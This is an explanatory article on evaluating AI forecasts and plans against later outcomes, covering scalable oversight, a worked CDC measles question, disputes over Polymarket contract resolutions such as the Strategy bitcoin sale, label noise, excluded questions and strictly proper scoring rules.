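# Judging AI forecasts and plans by outcomes that arrive later

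## What it means to check a forecast or plan against its outcome

A forecast is a claim about something that has not happened yet, usually with a probability attached. A plan is a course of action that someone proposes because they expect it to go better than the alternatives. A reviewer can judge either one by weighing its reasoning, or can wait and compare it with what happens. AI systems now write both, and a large advantage of waiting is that the reviewer doesn't need to be as capable as the author.

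AI safety researchers call the underlying problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions: making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), and supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs (Bowman and colleagues, 2022). The problem affects a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers that rate well. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) starts from the fact that this method depends on the raters' ability to tell right from wrong. Raters can report how convincing they find an epidemic forecast that is better than any they could produce, but the number of people who catch measles by December doesn't depend on how convincing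 the forecast was.

### How much a reader can tell

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which people make systematic errors of judgment. They argue that training on human approval makes this worse, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Experts can share a mistake for a long time even without AI. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues think that in most fields, later experiments or the behavior of real systems reveal such errors. They make an exception for AI alignment, where the outcome that reveals the error could be the deployment of a dangerous system.

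Forecasting tournaments offer more direct evidence about readers, because participants write down their reasons as well as their probabilities. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. In its last season, forecasters rated the usefulness of other people's written rationales on questions they had already forecast themselves. Across 5,190 rationales, the average rating correlated with the accuracy of the forecast at only r = .07. It correlated with the square root of the rationale's word count at r = .62, although length was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

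The .07 correlation understates how well readers judge forecasts. The raters saw the rationale without the probability, and the accuracy of a single forecast depends so much on luck that even a forecaster's record from the previous season correlated with it at only .13. When averaged over a forecaster's whole season, the ratings correlated with accuracy at .40. But past accuracy correlated with later accuracy at .70, in a somewhat different sample. So reading rationales gives some information about who forecasts well, and a record of outcomes appears to give more. The raters were also peers of the people they rated. A reader much less skilled than the author would presumably do worse, though we can't tell from this tournament.

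AI systems probably forecast short-range questions about public events better than most of the people who might review them. The usual human benchmark is the superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists several systems with accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. That comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation because its human forecasts date from 2024. In a more recent comparison, reported in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935).

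### One question from wording to score

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes forecasting questions and later settles them. It produced 1,499 questions between September 27 and October 2, 2025. One asked whether the CDC, the US public health agency, would report at least 2,000 measles cases for 2025 by December 31 (UTC). The source, threshold and deadline are part of the question's *resolution criteria*, the written rules for which facts, sources and dates settle it.

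The agents gathered evidence from the live web between October 21 and 27, and the forecasting models then worked from that evidence. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the general task as

$$\hat{\pi} = \hat{P}(Z = 1 \mid I_t), \qquad t < \tau,$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes, $I_t$ is the information available before the forecast date $t$, and $\tau$ is the date on which the question resolves. Everything in $I_t$ is fair game, and anything later is cheating.

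Here $I_t$ included the October count of 1,618 confirmed cases, 22 more than the week before, reported in CIDRAP's *US measles cases top 1,600 as South Carolina outbreak grows* (2025). Reaching 2,000 by the end of the year required another 382 cases in about ten weeks, or roughly 38 a week. At the latest weekly pace, the year would have ended near 1,840.

A careful forecaster would also look for a *base rate*, meaning how often events of this kind happen. The most useful one would be how often past outbreaks in under-vaccinated communities sped up over ten weeks. Annual case counts from 1993 to 2024 give a base rate of zero, since no year had even 1,618 cases, but that rate is useless because 2025 had already broken the pattern by October. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus have historically resolved yes, which is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about measles,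 but a forecast should also use evidence about measles itself.

Suppose one system answers 0.7 and cites the outbreak in South Carolina, then at 20 cases, and the larger one along the Utah–Arizona border. Another might answer 0.2 and cite the weekly pace of new cases. Both rationales would read well, and a reviewer without a background in epidemiology would have little basis for choosing between them.

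The measles page that the CDC (2025) updated on December 23 listed 2,012 confirmed cases, so the answer was yes. Settling a question once the outcome is known is called its *resolution*, and the person, vote, program or model that applies the criteria is the *resolver*. Bosse and colleagues ran three AI agents as resolvers in mid-January 2026, with a fourth to break disagreements. The *horizon*, the time between making the forecast and learning the outcome, was about nine weeks for anyone watching the CDC page. A no would have taken longer to confirm, since the count could have crossed 2,000 on any day up to the deadline.

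Even this clear case would have been ambiguous with a slightly higher threshold. The US measles count for 2025 stood at 2,065 on December 30, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *US Sees Highest Measles Case Count in Decades as Outbreaks Grow* (2026), and the CDC later raised its total for the year to 2,284. The CDC also assigns cases to years by the week in which the rash began, and its 2025 reporting year ran through January 3, 2026. These details don't matter for a threshold of 2,000. With a threshold of 2,100, however, the December 30 count would have given a no and the revised total a yes, so the criteria would have had to specify which one to use.

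Once the outcome is recorded, the forecast can be scored in two standard ways. In both, $p$ is the stated probability of yes, and $y$ is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

- The **Brier score** is $(p - y)^2$, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better.
- The **log score** is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: $\log p$ after a yes, $\log(1 - p)$ after a no. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

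The forecast of 0.7 earns a Brier score of 0.09, because 0.3 squared is 0.09. A no would have left a gap of 0.7 and a score of 0.49. With natural logarithms, its log score is −0.36 after a yes and would have been −1.20 after a no. Some other forecasts for comparison:

| Forecast | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Log, if yes | Log, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
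| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.99 scores twice as badly as a forecast of 0.7 on the Brier score and almost four times as badly on the log score, and a forecast of 1.0 gets a log score of minus infinity. Both scores are strictly proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe.

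Answering 0.5 to every question gives an average Brier score of 0.25. About 29% of the questions in the Bosse set resolved yes, so answering 0.29 every time would have scored about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model that Bosse and colleagues tested, averaged 0.134.

The yes on the measles question is evidence for the 0.7 forecast over the 0.2 forecast, but it doesn't prove that 0.7 was right. If the true chance was 0.2, a yes would still happen one time in five. A reviewer would need many more questions to know which system to trust.

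### Live tests and backtests

There are two ways to collect those questions. In a *live test*, nobody knows the outcomes when the systems make their forecasts. Metaculus ran one in early 2026 with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the organizers hid the forecasters' answers so the bots couldn't copy them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of test the gold standard.

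In a *backtest*, the tester picks a past date, tries to restrict the system to what people knew then, and asks about things that have happened since. Developers like backtests because they can score the answers immediately. The danger is *leakage*, which occurs when information about the outcome reaches the system. For example, the model may have trained on later news, or a search engine may return a page updated after that date.

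Some tests have features of both. Bosse and colleagues gathered their evidence before the outcomes were available, as in a live test, but different models forecast on different dates. Gemini 3 Pro came out near the end of 2025, so it used evidence that GPT-5 had collected in October, and its instructions gave the October date as the present.

Either kind of test needs something to compare the system with. One option is a *prediction market*, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, observers read the price as a probability of 0.7. Another option is superforecaster level, which *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the level of the best human forecasters, alone or pooled. On ForecastBench in 2024, that level was a Brier score of 0.096, compared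 with 0.121 for the median forecast of the general public.

### Why plans are harder to check

Evaluators can score a hundred AI systems' forecasts of measles cases against the same CDC count. They can't score a hundred rival plans this way, because usually only one is carried out.

New Mexico had a measles outbreak of 99 cases in 2025. According to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak* (2026), vaccine uptake rose by 55% during the state's response. If an AI system had drafted that response, a reviewer grading it would have both figures but no record of how many people would have fallen ill under a smaller campaign, one aimed at different counties, or no campaign at all. Neighboring Texas also had a major outbreak that year, but it differed from New Mexico in too many ways to serve as a comparison.

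A plan's author can help the reviewer by attaching forecasts that can be scored later, such as a probability of 0.7 that vaccine uptake rises by at least 40%. The score measures how well the author predicted the plan's results, and an author can predict the results of a mediocre plan accurately. It doesn't measure whether an untried alternative would have done better, which is harder to judge.

### Five difficulties

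Paleka and colleagues say the outcomes of a live test take months or even years to arrive. The developer may well have replaced the system by then.

Single outcomes are a noisy measure of forecasting skill. If an event's true chance is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 beats one who says 0.6 by an average of only 0.01 in Brier score per question. On any one question, the 0.7 forecast scores better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't.

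Outcomes seldom show which forecast of a rare event is better. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and another gives it 1 in 100, their Brier scores will be almost identical in every year without a catastrophe.

People dispute outcomes, and resolvers sometimes get them wrong. The prediction market Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially. An expert who rechecked 100 of the automated resolutions from Bosse and colleagues found 4 errors.

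Finally, a forecast or plan can alter the outcome. If health officials had read the 0.7, opened vaccination clinics and held the count below 2,000, the forecast would have scored badly because people acted on it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) calls such cases *performative prediction*.

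## Writing questions that can be settled, and handling disputed outcomes

Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to settle the question, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the answer. In November 2025 Polymarket opened its regulated US platform to a small group of testers. Traders had bet more than $59 million on whether the platform would launch before the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that they couldn't agree on whether letting in a few testers counted as going "live".

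### From a vague question to a usable one

"Will Polymarket launch in the US this year?" is a natural way to ask. A version that a stranger could settle is much longer:

> Will Polymarket's US platform be open to the public by December 31, 2025? The answer is yes if, at any time before 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on that date, adult residents of at least 25 states can open an account without an invitation and trade with real money. The resolver relies on Polymarket's announcements and help pages or, if those leave doubt, on reports from at least two of Reuters, the Associated Press and Bloomberg. Evidence published up to January 31, 2026 counts if it shows the platform was open by the deadline. If the launch is postponed past the deadline, the answer is no, whatever the reason. If the evidence still conflicts on January 31, the question is void.

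The first step is to replace words like "launch" with an event that an outsider can observe, such as opening an account and making a trade. The next is to set a threshold, such as twenty-five states, for settling the question if the event happens only in part. The number is arbitrary, but that does no harm as long as forecasters know it in advance.

Then the writer picks a source that should still exist when the question is settled, and a fallback in case it doesn't. This choice can subtly change the question. In December 2026 traders were disputing a Polymarket contract about wallets belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of bitcoin. According to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*, the rules depend on which wallets the firm Arkham identifies as Nakamoto's. Forecasters therefore have to predict activity in the wallets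 on Arkham's list, even if the list is wrong.

A deadline needs a time zone because midnight in New York in December is 5 a.m. UTC. It also needs a rule for evidence that arrives afterwards. Polymarket Guide's *Additional Clauses* describes several clauses that the platform uses. One delays resolution for a set period so the source can correct its figures, which is useful for earthquake magnitudes and would have helped with the CDC's revised measles count. Another makes the resolver wait for a late publication, such as a delayed economic report. A third allows early resolution when the result is certain, for example because the organizers have canceled the event.

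Without a clause on preliminary data, people tend to act on the first number they see. In a contract on whether a "megaquake" would happen before August, someone proposed an outcome shortly after the US Geological Survey, the contract's named source, reported a large enough earthquake. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* treats this as a case of relying on preliminary data, even though the number came from the right source.

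The month allowed for late evidence in the Polymarket question could delay settlement by a month whenever the answer is no. An easy way to find the remaining gaps in a draft question is to give it to two people with a few invented outcomes, such as a launch in 24 states or an app that crashes on its first day, and see whether they settle each one the same way.

### The Strategy dispute

An instructive recent dispute involved a question that looked clear. Strategy, Michael Saylor's company, formerly called MicroStrategy, held 843,706 bitcoin at the end of May 2026. Polymarket ran several contracts, with different deadlines, on whether it would sell any. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by June 30, 2026?* reproduces the rules of one of them, and the May 31 contract followed the same pattern. Both contracts would resolve yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern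 Time on the date in the title, and no otherwise. The primary source was information from the company and the public record of bitcoin transactions, but a consensus of credible reporting could also be used.

On June 1 Strategy filed a Form 8-K, which US-listed companies use to disclose significant events. According to the text reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, the company sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31. The figures run to 4:00 p.m. Eastern Time on May 31, so the sale was complete almost eight hours before the deadline. The sale was only about 0.004% of the company's bitcoin, but the rules set no minimum.

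According to the crypto firm Galaxy (2026), the price of a yes share then jumped from 10 cents to about 80. One trader bought some 700,000 shares at around 76 cents, expecting each to pay $1. At 1:00 p.m. Polymarket added "additional context" to the contract, stating that nothing had confirmed a sale within the time frame and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Yes shares fell below 1 cent within seconds.

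Polymarket leaves the formal decision to others. Under its published procedure, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else then has two hours to challenge it with an equal bond. After a second challenge, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA vote, and those with more tokens have more weight. In this case, users proposed "no" twice, and other users challenged it both times. On June 3, about 98.6% of the voting power backed "no", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

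Traders who had bet on yes objected that the deadline applied to the sale. The original rules didn't require Strategy to announce the sale by then, and the company's filing, the kind of evidence the rules put first, showed a sale in time. One trader quoted in The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) asked why Polymarket had kept the contract open on June 1 if evidence from that day couldn't count. Under Polymarket's documentation, notes of this kind can't change the "fundamental intent of the question", and these traders thought this one had.

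Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reported that token holders defended the outcome by pointing out that the announcement came after the deadline. This argument has some merit, because a contract needs some cutoff for evidence. Without one, a sale in May could be disclosed three years later, and no answer of "no" would ever be final.

But that is an argument for choosing a cutoff before people bet. Polymarket announced this one after the filing had appeared and traders had acted on it. Galaxy makes the same criticism, and although it held yes shares, anyone can check its point against the wording. Voters also had no settled custom to rely on. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* records broad agreement, in an earlier dispute about whether a strike had taken place, that information surfacing after the deadline should count. But Polymarket Guide's *Evolving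 Use of P4* quotes a voter who would reject anything that emerged after someone had proposed an outcome.

The 98.6% vote is weak evidence of who was right, because it mostly shows that voters followed Polymarket's note. Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications* explains that token holders have sometimes voted against such notes but now follow them as standard practice. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reported that two traders sued Polymarket in New York on July 3 for breach of contract and deceptive practices.

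One more sentence in the rules would probably have prevented the dispute. The answer would have been yes if the rules had counted any sale that Strategy disclosed within two weeks of the deadline, and no if they had counted only sales disclosed by the deadline. Either rule would be fine for testing forecasters. Galaxy proposes that platforms label every contract as one type or the other when they list it, and not change the label afterward.

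Without that sentence, a forecaster who gave yes a probability of 0.9 on May 30 was right about Strategy but got a Brier score of 0.81 instead of 0.01.

### Strict wording and the spirit of the question

In the Strategy case the wording was fairly clear and the ruling departed from it. Other disputes arise because the wording doesn't settle the question. In 2025 Polymarket users traded about $237 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July, under rules that didn't define "suit". According to the Polymarket Guide, users decided early on that it meant a Western-style suit, and token holders broadly agreed that Zelenskyy hadn't worn one. Many people on social media thought the answer should be yes, but Polymarket eventually stated that no consensus of credible reporting supported that answer.

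A different gap appeared in June 2026, in a $345 million contract on peace with Iran. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes an interim agreement that might not meet the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace. That word excludes some partial deals, but it is hard to check on the day of signing, because a treaty can collapse within a month or last for decades whether it is called permanent or interim. A requirement that both governments sign a text with no expiry date would have been easier to apply, though it might have missed what traders cared about.

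Resolving a question by its strict wording lets forecasters predict how the resolver will rule and lets different resolvers reach the same answer. It can also give silly results, such as counting a release to a dozen testers as a "launch". Following the spirit of the question avoids some of those results, but somebody has to work out what that spirit was after the event, often when they already know which answer they'd like.

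Strict wording seems the better default for testing AI systems. Galaxy complains that Polymarket's precedents sit in community archives and Discord threads that most traders have never seen. An AI system that receives only the text of a question is in an even worse position, and a test that relies on unwritten conventions will mark it wrong for not knowing them. If the wording gives no answer, the evaluator can still go by the spirit of the question. If two careful readers still can't agree, the evaluator can void the question. People who had bet on the question would dislike that, but it does relatively little harm to a test if it happens rarely.

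### Choosing a resolver

The simplest way to settle a disputed question is to let the platform's staff decide, as Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket, does. Staff can act quickly and they know what they meant by the question, but their employer may earn more if trading continues. The Polymarket Guide describes a contract on whether Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of Jeffrey Epstein, would testify before Congress in 2025. When a House committee subpoenaed Maxwell for a prison interview, traders couldn't tell whether that would count. In the guide's account, Polymarket worded its note on the contract to preserve the ambiguity and keep the market open.

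UMA defends such notes with a more favorable example, a contract on whether the US would ban TikTok. In its note, Polymarket told traders and voters that the Supreme Court had upheld a law banning the app. This can help when a legal question depends on a document that few traders have read.

Letting token holders vote takes the decision away from the company but creates other conflicts of interest. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of voting records, which found that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

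Barron's (2026) found more conflicts in a random sample of 50 contracts that went to a vote. In 36 of them, some voters had live bets on the outcome, and in every case they voted the way they had bet. This doesn't prove that they voted dishonestly, since someone who sincerely believes the answer is no will both bet on no and vote for it. But it leaves no way to tell the honest voters from the others. (Money on an outcome can also give traders a reason to interfere with the event itself.)

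Polymarket's defense is that voters must stake tokens and lose some for incorrect votes. But the vote itself determines which answer is correct, so the penalty falls on voters who disagree with the majority. A voter who wants to keep their tokens should vote the way they expect the others to. Usually the easiest prediction is that the others will vote truthfully, but after a note like the one on Strategy, the easiest prediction is that they will follow the note.

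How much this matters for a test depends on how many of its questions go to a vote. Polymarket told the *Journal* that only 0.2% of contracts do, according to Webull, so even if every vote were wrong, only 2 outcomes in 1,000 would be affected. That is reassuring for a test that samples contracts at random, but less so for one that picks heavily traded contracts, because the best-known disputes have involved hundreds of millions of dollars. Galaxy also counted more than 1,150 disputed markets by early June 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

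Questions settled by an official data feed don't need a vote. Polymarket uses a feed for contracts on whether a cryptocurrency's price will go up or down during a set period. A program compares an average of recent prices at the start with the same kind of average at the end, and a tie counts as up. The same observations always give the same answer. This method works well for prices, temperatures and other published numbers, apart from the problem of revisions, but it can't settle questions such as whether a peace deal is permanent.

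Language models that look up the answer can resolve a much wider range of questions. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for a resolver that searched the web with Perplexity, an AI search service. An expert who checked 100 resolutions from Bosse and colleagues found 4 errors, which fits that range, although with a sample that small the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Both sets of questions came from systems designed to write resolvable ones. Models would presumably do worse, as people do, on questions that depend on the meaning of words like "suit" or "permanent".

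*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to settle 5,620 questions without showing it the forecasts. A resolver that sees a forecast might lean toward the predicted answer, and its errors would then reward the forecaster. Even without seeing the forecasts, the resolver can still misread an ambiguous question in the same way as the forecaster.

Most questions are easy to settle, so it makes sense to focus human review on the rest. UMA describes a version of this for Polymarket's proposals. An automated review lets an ordinary sports result through after perhaps 15 minutes, while a flagged proposal about geopolitics stays open until a human team ends the review. An AI test could similarly use data feeds where they exist and language models elsewhere. People would check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, which is needed to estimate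 the error rate.

### Scoring forecasts against a faulty record

Errors in the recorded outcomes are called *label noise*, and they change which forecast gets the best score. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability $p$, and the resolver records the wrong answer with probability $e$, whatever the true answer is. The record will show yes if the event happens and the resolver gets it right, or if it doesn't happen and the resolver gets it wrong. The probability of a recorded yes is therefore

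$$r = p(1-e) + (1-p)e.$$

A forecaster who reports $q$ has an expected log score of $r\log q + (1-r)\log(1-q)$. The log and Brier scores are both strictly proper, so the best report under either is $q = r$. With $p = 0.999$ and $e = 0.02$, the best report is about 0.979. The table gives the best report for error rates in the range that Paleka and colleagues cite.

| Belief | 1% errors | 2% errors | 5% errors |
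|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.696 | 0.692 | 0.680 |
| 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.949 |

Allowing for wrongly resolved questions barely changes a moderate forecast, but it changes a near-certain one enough to matter for the log score. If 2% of questions are resolved wrongly, a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.999 gets an expected log score of −0.146 by reporting 0.999, compared with −0.102 by reporting 0.979. The expected Brier scores are almost the same, 0.0209 and 0.0205. An evaluator who doesn't trust the recorded outcomes therefore has a good reason to report the Brier score alongside the log score.

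Paleka and colleagues prove a related result for a forecaster who keeps every probability within fixed limits. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best lower limit for the log score is $2e/(1+2e)$, where $e$ is the error rate, with a matching upper limit. For a 2% error rate, the limits are 0.038 and 0.962. The average gain is only about 0.0008 per question, because few questions in such a set are close to certain. The gain would be much larger on a test full of near-certain questions.

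Both scores now reward predicting the resolver's decision, even when it differs from what happened. After Polymarket posted its note on Strategy, a yes share cost less than 1 cent even though the company had disclosed the sale. That price predicted the vote very well but was badly wrong about whether Strategy had sold bitcoin. Researchers who use market prices as a benchmark for AI systems include such prices in their comparisons.

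Real errors also tend to run in one direction. A rule that excludes late disclosures turns some true yeses into noes, but never the reverse. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a company will sell, but expects half of such sales to come to light too late to count. The forecaster should then report 0.15, the chance that the question will resolve yes. Someone who later reads 0.15 as the probability of a sale will have half the forecaster's actual estimate.

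Errors in rulings aren't always independent. According to the Polymarket Guide, a note on one contract can apply to other open contracts with similar wording. For example, a note about whether Elon Musk still headed a US government department could guide several contracts on his departure. One bad ruling can therefore make several outcomes wrong, and adding more contracts of the same kind won't average out the error.

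When events are rare, even a resolver with a low error rate can record more false yeses than real ones. Among 1,000 questions about events that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, a resolver with a 2% error rate will record about 20 false yeses and, on average, one real one. A person would have to recheck every yes before the scores could be trusted.

### Questions that drop out of the test

Evaluators often leave out late or doubtful outcomes, but doing so can distort the results more than a few wrong labels would.

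Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a different event will happen by December 31, and 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. At the end of June, about 15 questions have resolved yes and none has resolved no, because a question can't resolve no before the deadline. If an evaluator scores only those 15, a system that always answers 1.0 gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and one that always answers 0.3, the true rate, gets 0.49. At the end of the year, the first system scores 0.70 and the second 0.21.

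Real datasets contain milder versions of this. Paleka and colleagues examined a set of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could be in the set only if the answer was yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this set, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. They propose keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the evaluation. In practice, that means grouping questions by deadline and ignoring when each one resolved.

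Late reporting causes a similar bias when bad news takes longer to arrive. If 60 of 100 companies make a profit and 10 of the 40 loss-makers publish their accounts late, dropping those 10 raises the share of profitable companies from 60% to 67%. A forecaster who gave each company a 0.6 chance of profit then looks too pessimistic. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes questions whose outcomes aren't available at the scheduled time. Turtel and colleagues discard those that their resolver can't settle with high confidence. In some subjects, such filters probably remove more questions with the answer no than yes, since journalists seldom report that something didn't happen.

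Voiding questions also changes the best forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a contract a 30% chance of resolving yes, a 50% chance of resolving no and a 20% chance of being voided. If void questions don't count, the best forecast is 30% divided by 80%, or 37.5%. UMA voters can also choose "unknown" or 50–50. If the platform pays half to each side in that case, and this outcome has the 20% chance instead of a void, a fair price for yes on a $1 contract would be 40 cents. Neither 37.5% nor 40% is the forecaster's probability that the event will happen.

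An evaluator can limit the damage by fixing the grounds for voiding a question in advance, waiting until the reporting window has closed, and publishing how many questions were excluded and why. The evaluator can also calculate how much the missing questions could change the score. If 50 questions out of 1,000 are missing and a system averages a Brier score of 0.15 on the rest, its average on the full set could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.19. The range will usually be narrower if the evaluator scores the system's actual forecasts on the missing questions, first as if all the answers were yes and then as if they were all no.

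## Scoring probabilities, and what the scores miss

Even with a clean record of outcomes, some natural scoring rules give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. Suppose the penalty is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), without the squaring used in the Brier score. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 chance and reports 0.7 will be penalized 0.3 if it happens and 0.7 if it doesn't, for an expected penalty of 0.42. Reporting 1.0 lowers the expected penalty to 0.3. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event is more likely than not always minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 1.0.

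### Strict propriety

Let $p$ be the probability of yes that a forecaster believes, $q$ the probability they report, and $S(q,y)$ the score when the outcome is $y$, with higher scores better. The forecaster's expected score is

$$\bar S(q;p) = p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0).$$

The rule is *proper* if $\bar S(p;p) \ge \bar S(q;p)$ for every $p$ and $q$, so no other report does better than the honest one. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when $q = p$, so every other report does worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the same definition for outcomes of any kind.

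The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Lower is better here, and the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster can't change $p(1-p)$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$. A forecaster who states exactly the right probability should therefore still expect a score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 for an event with a true chance of 0.7.

For the log score, the expected value is $p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$. Its slope with respect to $q$ is

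$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{p-q}{q(1-q)},$$

which is positive when $q$ is below $p$ and negative when $q$ is above it. The expected score therefore rises until $q = p$ and falls afterwards.

Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast is on the right side of 50%, is not strictly proper. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) imagine an event with a true chance of 0.6, for which Alice reports 0.6 and Bob reports 1.0. Both have an expected accuracy of 60%, as would anyone who reported 0.51. Honest reporting never lowers a forecaster's expected accuracy, so accuracy is proper in the weak sense, but it gives forecasters no reason to reveal more than which side of 50% they favor. Alice does have the better expected Brier score, 0.24 against Bob's 0.40.

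Accuracy is even less informative when events are rare. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts had been correct. Tornadoes strike so few places on any given day that a forecaster who never predicted one would also be correct a very high percentage of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) treats the case as an important event in the history of checking forecasts.

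### Why convex curves give proper scores

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and they share a structure that Leonard Savage described in 1971. Take a strictly convex function $G$ on the probabilities from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that bends upward everywhere, and let $G'$ be its slope. Then set

$$S(q,1) = G(q) + (1-q)G'(q), \qquad S(q,0) = G(q) - q\,G'(q).$$

Putting these into the formula for the expected score gives

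$$\bar S(q;p) = G(q) + (p-q)\,G'(q).$$

The right-hand side is the height at $p$ of the tangent to the curve at $q$. Because the curve bends upward, the tangent lies below it everywhere except at $q$. A forecaster's expected score is therefore at most $G(p)$, and it reaches $G(p)$ only when $q = p$. Gneiting and Raftery also prove the converse, that apart from some technical exceptions, every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex function in this way.

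The Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, comes from $G(p) = -p(1-p)$. The log score comes from $G(p) = p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$. The gap between the curve and the tangent is the expected cost of misreporting, and the shape of the curve determines which misreports cost most. For the Brier score the gap is $(p-q)^2$. For the log score it is

$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

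Reporting 0.6 for a fair coin worsens the expected Brier score by 0.010 and the expected log score by 0.020. Reporting 0.001 for an event with a true chance of 0.01 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008, less than a hundredth as much as the coin error, but it worsens the expected log score by 0.014, about two thirds as much. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls the choice of rule a value judgment because forecasts of 0.01 and 0.001 are very different under the log score but nearly the same under the Brier score.

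### Forecasts of numbers

The measles question in the first section asked only whether the count would reach 2,000. A forecaster could instead give a probability for every possible count. The usual score for such a forecast is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the count will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual count, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

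where $\mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}$ is 1 if $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. For each $z$, the quantity inside the integral is the Brier score on the question "Will the count be at most $z$?" CRPS adds these scores up over all thresholds, and lower is better.

Suppose a forecaster gave even odds to 1,900 and 2,100 cases, and the outcome was the CDC's December 23 figure of 2,012. At every threshold between 1,900 and 2,100, the forecast probability is 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 either way. At all other thresholds the forecast is certain and right, so the Brier score is 0. The CRPS is therefore 0.25 × 200, or 50 cases. A forecaster who had named 2,100 with certainty would have scored 88, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute error.

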